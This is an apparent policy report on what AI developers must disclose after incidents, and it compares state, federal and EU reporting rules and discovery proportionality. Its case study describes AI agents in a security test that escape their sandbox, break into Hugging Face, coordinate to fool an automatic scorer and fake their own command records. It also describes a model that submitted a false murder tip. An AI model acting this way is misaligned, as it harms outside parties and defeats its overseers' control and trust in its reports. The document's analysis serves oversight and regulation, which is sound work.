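# What AI developers must disclose to regulators after an incident: proportionality, lost records and safe harbours

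## Who holds the evidence after an AI incident

When an AI system causes harm, or escapes the limits its developer set for it, the developer usually holds most of the records that show what happened. A regulator learns little beyond what the company recorded, kept and handed over. Legislators have therefore begun to require disclosure from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Disclosure costs money, exposes trade secrets and can supply evidence against the company that complies, so the law tends to limit what it requires. How far the law can safely limit disclosure depends on how much an outsider could find out without the developer's help.

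### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One incident lets us look unusually closely at who holds the evidence, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators each published an account of it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test used agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they got past both barriers. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets and copied four private code repositories.

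Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack, that it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and that it had gone to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the agents.

OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as how OpenAI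 learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI added to its account over the next five weeks. Its July 21 notice (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that agents had also used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services. The August 26 technical report described earlier events. In May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI replaced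 the server and resumed cyber testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published their findings the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, about 700 of which later joined the attack. OpenAI described the agents as looking for the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.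 The evidence for this is only suggestive. Of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, an AI classifier tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, but it also tagged 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. Still, a regulator who had only OpenAI's account would not have known that the motive was open to dispute.

### What the investigators could and could not see

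OpenAI invited this investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI had investigated it. The period in scope began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6.

METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their text and limited them to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

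Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. A regulator would not face this pressure in the same way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked that outside experts also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

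### The kinds of evidence

An incident like this one leaves records in several places, some of them outside the developer's control. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later technical timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside code sandbox the agents had used. The table lists what an outsider could have obtained or rebuilt without OpenAI's help.

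| Evidence | What it records | Could an outsider get it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Each agent's actions, step by step | In part. Hugging Face recovered the actions that passed through the outside sandbox, but not those that stayed inside OpenAI. |
| Reasoning traces | The text a model writes for itself as it works, also called its chain of thought | No. |
| System logs | Logins, commands and network traffic on each server | In part. Every victim and service provider holds its own share. |
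| Prompts and settings | The agents' instructions, their budgets, and which safeguards were off | Mostly no. The paper describing ExploitGym is public, but OpenAI's configuration is not. |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | No. Customers can query GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on; they cannot query the prototype at all. |
| Test environment | The servers, tools and network rules around the agents | No exact copy. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's set-up, and OpenAI has since rebuilt or removed much of it. |
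| Staff messages | What employees knew, and what they decided | No, unless an employee talks. |

Hugging Face, a technically strong victim with good logs, could establish when the attack happened, which systems it reached and that the attacker was automated. It even found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. But it could not have learned what the agents' instructions were, why they attacked, or that OpenAI's staff had looked at an earlier stage of the same behaviour in June and let it continue.

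Investigators who lack records of an event can sometimes restage it, but this works badly with AI agents. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but if they are even roughly right, an outsider who repeated the test on the public product would probably see almost no attacks. The July attack also depended on chance and on the number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, one happened to start the message board that the others adopted, and later events followed from what they wrote to each other. A faithful rerun would need the prototype, the settings and the old servers, and might still turn out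 differently.

Even the developer's original records were incomplete. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Technical resets had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own commands, as an experiment in deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small fakes that were easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

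### Three duties

The law can ask three different things of a company that holds such records.

A **reporting duty** requires a company to tell a regulator about an incident without being asked. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST for a May 2026 workshop, defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. It distinguishes this from information sharing, the general exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. OpenAI's blog posts and its talk at the Black Hat security conference were information sharing. State law may also have required a formal report of the incident.

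An **information demand** is a regulator's binding order to produce documents or answers, such as a subpoena. The company must answer it, and how much the regulator gets depends on how the order is worded.

A **preservation duty** obliges the company to keep records that may be needed as evidence, including records it would normally delete.

These three duties are separate, as the July case shows, though people often assume that a company that has "been transparent" has met them all. Nothing in the published accounts establishes that OpenAI breached any of them, and METR had no legal power to demand anything. The analysis below therefore uses the facts of the case but assumes for the sake of argument that the duties applied.

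On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and preserved its storage. It told the server's manufacturer about the flaw on July 6, but the public did not learn of the episode until later. If a law had required a company to report when AI agents seize administrator control of its own systems, even perfectly preserved storage would not have met that requirement.

Two weeks later, the evidence could easily have been lost. When OpenAI discovered the wider compromise, it wiped and reinstalled the affected machines and began to rebuild the cluster, database and storage. Any competent security team would do the same, but this destroys evidence unless someone copies it first. OpenAI did copy files from the outside account, and it collected the contents of the message board on July 20. A company that skipped the copying and filed a prompt report on July 21 would have met its reporting duty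 but left the regulator with nothing to check the report against.

It remains unclear whether the messages on the earlier board still exist. OpenAI attested to the investigators that switching to a fresh server on July 6 erased them. According to its own technical report, however, staff preserved the old server's storage the day before. Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and the old messages survive on the preserved disk, but in that case "erased" is misleading.

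A company can also comply with the wording of a demand and still omit most of the relevant activity. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. An order for "transcripts showing signs of the intrusion" would arguably have required no more, yet those transcripts contained only roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On August 3, METR proposed a much broader set as an option, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the transcripts it had already shared because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. It supplied a far more complete set in mid-August. If a regulator had requested the broader set in a binding order with a deadline, OpenAI's reply could have been a breach, even if it had kept every record and filed a full report.

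### Three ways of not knowing

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side knows facts that the other cannot observe or easily check. Between a regulator and an AI developer, this asymmetry takes three forms, which need different remedies.

The regulator may not know that an incident happened. In this case, the public found out because Hugging Face was a victim, had its own logs and chose to publish. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server in June and July had no such victim, and their compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19 mostly had none either. Regulators can count on hearing about events like these only if the company has a duty to report them and notices them. For nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI had records of its own agents' attack but did not know it had happened. If the duty starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, companies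 with good monitoring therefore face obligations earlier.

A regulator may also know of an incident without knowing what records exist, so it cannot request a particular dataset by name. Wijk and colleagues checked for missing records by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. In an early version of this test, they could not trace most of the messages, which told them that transcripts were missing. With the final set of transcripts, they traced 93 messages to the exact action and tied six more to a likely author. The method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so each can reveal gaps in the other. A regulator could use the same method if the company had preserved both.

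In the last form, the regulator cannot interpret the records even after full disclosure. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of words), far too much for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Its safety filters also blocked some of the work until OpenAI switched them off. Hugging Face had met the same obstacle in July, when commercial models refused to process the attack logs, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines. To make much use of records on this scale, a regulator would need a model that will process them, the computing power to run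 it and staff who can tell when it is wrong.

Developers' duties to report incidents, answer questions and preserve records need limits. The records of this incident contained stolen credentials, working attack methods and details of training that OpenAI treats as trade secrets, and collecting them took staff away from an emergency. METR's worry about scaring off the next company applies even more to an agency that can impose fines. It is hard to set limits that are fair to developers and still keep the regulator informed.

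## What must be reported, how soon and in what detail

A law that requires companies to report incidents can limit their burden by raising the threshold for reporting, allowing more time, or requiring less detail. A high threshold leaves the regulator worst off. An agency that receives a thin or late report at least knows to ask for more, but it may never hear of an event that falls below the threshold.

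### The laws and bills

California's SB 53, which has applied since the start of 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations involved in training (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). These developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.

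New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the governor's amendments made it similar but not identical to the California law. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, defines a reportable incident the same way as the New York and California laws.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The threshold for these models is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. A Code of Practice sets out how to report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

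Two federal bills would add national reporting duties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July, with Lori Trahan among the sponsors. Reports under it would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Its duty would apply to developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce decides could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, with no fixed computing threshold.

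| Law or bill | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model's deception of its developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether internal use was involved |
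| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Chain of events, root cause, patterns found in monitoring, corrective measures |
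| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, or catastrophic harm; deception as in California | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved; regulations may add more |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | A model's attempts to escape control, theft of weights, certain dangerous capabilities, and near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; faster if serious harm is imminent or continuing | Description, date of discovery, known causes, implications for security |

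### The July attack under state law

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
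- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the legal research group LawAI applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack. They concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it, and expected this to disappoint many people who look to the state laws to require reporting.

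The conditions on weights, catastrophe and loss of control all require actual harm, and the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. This requirement is oddest for loss of control. About 700 agents joined a break-in that lasted three days, and OpenAI took another week to learn that it was responsible. Under these laws, that does not count as losing control of a model unless someone gets hurt, though most people would call it that. Arnold and Llerena object that a government will usually hear about mass casualties without a special reporting law, so a trigger set at that level gives it little new information.

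That leaves deception, and each part of its definition is open to argument. The agents tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting past its restrictions. On another reading, they simply used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August investigation strengthened the case that deception had occurred. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had faked parts of their own command records as an experiment in deceiving the automatic scorer. That is deception in the ordinary sense, but it may not satisfy the statute. OpenAI could reply that a scorer grades answers and is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

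The exception for tests is less likely to help OpenAI. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, nobody designed ExploitGym to elicit an attack on a real company.

They think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking skill makes an AI agent more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in with no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths. A reasonable counterargument is that the catastrophic risks SB 53 requires large developers to manage include autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of developers' control, and the July agents did both on a small scale. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a small attack "demonstrates" a higher risk of an enormous one, and the developer's own lawyers are the first to decide.

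This is the basis of Arnold and Llerena's more general objection. A report is meant to give the government the facts it needs to judge an incident, but under the state laws a report is due only after somebody has judged those facts. The July case supports their objection. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it found the Hugging Face credentials, California's 15-day reporting period ended on August 4. The investigators did not receive anything close to a full set of transcripts until mid-August, and the evidence of faked records became public on August 26.

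The developer has the transcripts from the beginning and can search them itself, but a company that doubts whether it must report an incident has little reason to search millions of words for proof that it must.

OpenAI may have filed a report with California anyway. The public cannot easily find out, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

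### What changes without the harm requirement

The FRONTIER Act keeps the deception clause almost word for word, including the condition about catastrophic risk, but drops the requirement of death or injury from the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack as a loss of control, and no one would have needed to settle what the agents intended or how much the attack revealed about future disasters.

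"Probably" is necessary because the bill does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it could have switched off at any moment. A lawyer could even cite the on-call staff's advice on June 27 to let the ExploitGym run continue as evidence that people were still in charge. Defining loss of control to include any model getting out of its test environment without permission would close this gap.

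Removing the harm requirement could also have led to an earlier report. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its internal server on July 5. If that discovery and the June 27 warning gave it reasonable grounds to believe that agents had escaped their controls, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The government would then have known about the problem before the attack, though the report might not have prevented it, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to review reports but not to act on them. The state laws would not have required OpenAI to report the takeover unless it met the deception test.

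The AI Incident Reporting Act also covers a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, whether or not they succeed. It covers near misses too, but only those in which serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented solely by something other than the developer's own precautions, such as luck or a third party's actions. Some of its reporting triggers require no event. For example, a developer would have to report that a model could materially speed up attacks on critical infrastructure, even if the model had never attacked anything.

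OpenAI might have tried to use the bill's exception for behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to elicit it. The exception applies only if the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The research prototype was never deployed, and OpenAI's preliminary tests suggested that attacks were far rarer with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale. And ExploitGym tested attacks inside a closed environment, so it is hard to see how it could have "solely" elicited an attack on an outside company.

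The prototype's status could matter even more under EU law. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. The prototype behind most of the July agents fits that description. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might therefore have applied only because a model already on sale was involved. A similar attack by unreleased models alone could fall outside the Code.

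Arnold and Llerena think governments most need to know about unreleased models. Developers are likely to be the first users of their own most capable systems, and often run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Arnold and Llerena propose deciding whether an event must be reported by how much it would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and failures of safety measures would all qualify. This standard is vague, so they would give an agency limited power to write and revise the details.

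### The case for narrower triggers

The companies that would have to file these reports see dangers in broad reporting requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains why in a May 2026 issue brief with the same title as the NIST slides. It accepts that near misses and odd results can matter for safety, but argues that they should generally be shared through voluntary channels. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with limits on how recipients may use it.

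This kind of exchange depends on trust. Suppose a researcher tells colleagues at another company about an agent that behaved strangely in testing. If the message also proves that the researcher's employer had reason to believe a reportable event had occurred, the legal deadline for reporting it starts to run. The employer's lawyers will then want to approve such messages in advance, and researchers will send fewer. The Forum therefore warns against rules under which taking part in information sharing triggers a reporting duty. It adds that broad definitions could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, and that vague ones would lead companies to report different things, making their reports impossible to compare.

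The Forum represents companies with an interest in fewer obligations, and it gives no examples or figures to support its statement that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. Members have so far shared information mainly with one another. Early warnings shared only among members may help other developers but do not help regulators, and the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

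The worry about volume is more convincing, though it applies very differently to the two federal bills. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt to get around a safeguard were reportable, as a literal reading of the AI Incident Reporting Act suggests, the Secretary of Commerce could receive thousands of reports. Actual break-ins at outside organisations seem to be far rarer. In July, Anthropic announced that it had found three in a review of more than 141,000 test runs (Chan 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). An agency could handle that many reports, but the count comes from one company's review of its own tests, so the true rate may be higher.

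The Forum's demand for definitions "specific enough to be consistently applied" also counts against the present state laws. Few people would say that a rule meets this standard if it depends on whether a machine used deceptive techniques in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A trigger can be both broad and precise. For example, "An AI agent gained unauthorised access to a system outside its test environment" would cover incidents in which nobody was hurt, and an engineer could apply it without legal advice.

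When the risk is unclear, European data protection law favours a report, whereas the deception clause in the state AI laws favours silence. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The organisation makes this judgement itself, but it must document even the breaches it does not report, so that the authority can check. Many companies find the European rule burdensome. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to require notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. The European Parliament and the Council must approve these changes before they take effect. Even under the proposed rule, an organisation would have to estimate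 the danger to the people whose data it lost, which is easier than judging whether a small attack by AI agents makes a catastrophe more likely.

### When the clock starts

The effect of a short deadline depends on what starts the clock. None of the US laws and bills whose deadlines appear above starts it at the event itself, and rightly, because the time could then run out before anyone knew there was something to report. If a 72-hour limit had run from the first break-in at Hugging Face on July 11, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 14, six days before the company knew that it was responsible.

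California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". This could mean discovering that the event happened, or discovering that it meets the definition. These dates could be weeks apart if the company needs a long investigation to decide whether its model was deceptive. On the second reading, time spent on legal analysis would not count towards the 15 days.

The federal bills start the clock at an earlier stage of knowledge. The FRONTIER Act starts it once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the AI Incident Reporting Act starts it once the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The two tests could lead to different results for a company that has the evidence but fails to understand it. If the facts that OpenAI's responders had on June 27 were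 sufficient, the FRONTIER clock would have started regardless of how staff interpreted them. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, OpenAI could argue that the clock had not started because nobody believed anything reportable had happened.

If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, a report would have been due by July 23 under a 72-hour rule, July 25 under the EU Code's five-day rule, July 27 under a seven-day rule and August 4 in California. OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 would then have come before every deadline, even though the attack had started ten days earlier.

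A less serious incident at Anthropic shows the problem more clearly. On July 18, 2026, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which quotes Anthropic's report, the company was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

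Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports, citing the police department's statement, that Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to tell the people affected. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of the state laws or federal bills would clearly have required a report of this incident. It injured nobody, and the model does not seem to have evaded its instructions. If one of them had required a report, the nine days between discovery and notification would have been well within California's limit, but two days over a seven-day limit and six days over a 72-hour limit. The 72 days before discovery, almost nine-tenths of the delay, would not have counted under any of these rules.

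A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not penalise slow detection. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A developer that never carried out such a review would have nothing to report, so no deadline would apply. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours does not help with this and may make it slightly worse, because it adds to the burden on developers that find an incident but not on those that overlook one. Legislators would have to address detection separately, for example by requiring a minimum level of monitoring or by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

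### What the report must contain

California requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements for the July attack with a few sentences explaining that agents in an internal security test had broken into another company's systems and subverted its controls. It would not have had to mention the takeover of its own server or the decision in June to let the run continue.

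Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know after such an event. Some of their questions, which they credit to Stephen Casper, concern how alarming the behaviour was: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how much work it took to stop them, and how the models differed from those on sale. Others concern how the company detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. In July nobody outside OpenAI could have answered the last question. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and California's content rules would not have required OpenAI to disclose that.

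The FRONTIER Act is little better. It would require the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and would leave anything more to regulations that the Under Secretary might write. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a detailed description, along with any known cause, weakness or failed safeguard. Developers must provide these details only "to the extent known at the time of submission", but must send supplements as they learn more. In California, a developer that discovers new information may amend its report but does not have to.

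In the US, California and the FRONTIER Act require the date of the incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act requires the date or period of its discovery, but none of the three expressly requires both. A regulator needs both dates to work out how long the developer took to notice the incident, a delay that the reporting deadlines don't count. The police in Philadelphia could criticise the 72 days only because Anthropic told them when it had found the tip. Reporting a second date would take a developer almost no effort.

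The EU Code requires much more. Signatories must describe the chain of events and its root cause, any patterns their monitoring has detected, and the measures they have taken or recommend. They can provide this information in stages, but after the initial report they must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Reporting in stages answers one of the Frontier Model Forum's better objections, that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes a finished root-cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena also favour a simple notice followed by a fuller account where a full report would get in the way of the emergency response. They would also match the content to the trigger, requiring only a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed account for a narrow range. The state laws combine a narrow trigger with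 brief content, so the regulator gets few reports with little in each. According to the Carnegie report, California still needs to secure sufficient information on serious incidents.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

The false tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic found in late September and reported to the authorities. Its agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

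The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force declared that AI companies must report any security breach immediately, cooperate with the institutions affected and repair the damage. It called this a critical national security duty and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. It did not specify any penalties, and a White House statement does not have the force of a statute. Immediate reporting would have eliminated the nine days that Anthropic took to contact the police, but not the 72 days before discovery.

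On October 17, Clayton said a central priority for the task force was to establish how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making such reports mandatory. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until the beginning of February 2027, to send its recommendations to the president.

Congress could act first, but the FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would also replace much of what the states have done. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose new duties on frontier developers for incident reporting, transparency or independent audits of catastrophic risk, and it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws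 the clause targets. For incident reports, a faster and broader federal rule would replace California's 15-day deadline and harm requirement, with equally modest content requirements. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports.

California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent or stricter federal standard, which developers may then comply with instead. The two federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. The task force's recommendations are due about a month later.

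## Proportionality in lawsuits and in regulators' demands

A regulator that receives a few sentences about an incident will want more, and the developer may well answer that more would cost too much to produce. US courts regularly deal with this argument in civil lawsuits, where each side can make the other hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Under the principle of proportionality, a party can obtain information only if its importance and likely value justify the burden of producing it. Regulators usually have an easier test to meet. The difference matters most when only the company knows what its records contain.

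### The federal rule

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, defines what one party may obtain from another. The information must be relevant to a claim or defence, it must not be privileged (as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer are), and it must be "proportional to the needs of the case". To decide whether it is proportional, a judge considers six factors:

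- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- the parties' relative access to relevant information;
- the parties' resources;
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues;
- whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit.

The factors have no fixed weights, so a lawsuit over a small sum can still justify expensive discovery if it concerns, say, civil rights or public safety.

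Five of the six factors date from 1983 or 1993. For two decades they were in a separate paragraph about when judges should limit discovery, and lawyers could treat relevance as the real test. *New Rules, New Opportunities* (Campbell, 2015) describes a conference at Duke University in May 2010 where some 200 judges, lawyers and academics reviewed the system. They thought it worked reasonably well but wanted greater proportionality, among other changes. The committee that drafts the rules concluded that judges and lawyers were not invoking the existing limits often enough. Since December 1, 2015, the factors have therefore been part of the definition of what a party may obtain, which now excludes disproportionate requests as well as irrelevant ones.

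According to the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015), the committee received more than 2,000 public comments on its proposals, and many commenters worried that some of the factors were ambiguous. Plaintiffs' lawyers also feared that they would have to prove a request proportional before they had seen any evidence. The committee answered in its official note that the change did not place this burden on them, and that an opponent could not refuse a request with a boilerplate objection. The change may have had only a modest effect. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a study of how courts applied the new rule in class actions, concluded that courts still allowed discovery liberally on whether a case could proceed as a class action.

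### When one side has most of the information

The only new factor in 2015 was relative access to information. In its note, the committee described cases in which one party, often an individual, has very little relevant information while the other has vast amounts. It said the burden of responding to discovery in such cases "lies heavier on the party who has more information, and properly so".

If the victim of a break-in by AI agents sued the developer, the parties' relative access to information would help the victim obtain the agents' reasoning traces and the developer's staff messages, which only the developer holds. It would help much less with records of actions that the victim had already reconstructed from its own logs, so it is only a weak reason to make the developer produce everything.

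The committee also said what each party should explain. A party that complains of undue burden usually has the best, and perhaps the only, information about that burden, so it should supply the details. A party that calls a request important should explain how the information bears on the issues. This is fair when the requesting party knows enough to explain, but in July 2026 Hugging Face could not have explained why OpenAI's on-call messages of June 27 mattered, because it did not know they existed.

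Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a company need not search sources of electronic records, such as old backup tapes, that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". If the other side challenges this, the company must prove the undue burden or cost. Even if it does, the judge can order the search for good cause and attach conditions, such as making the requesting party pay part of the cost.

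METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's statement that it could not reconstruct the times of individual agent actions. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have had to support that statement with evidence if the other side objected.

When the committee added this rule in 2006, it explained that the word "identifies" means a company should list, by category or type, the sources it is not searching. Such a list could be almost as useful as some of the records to a regulator that does not know what records exist.

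### An example with numbers

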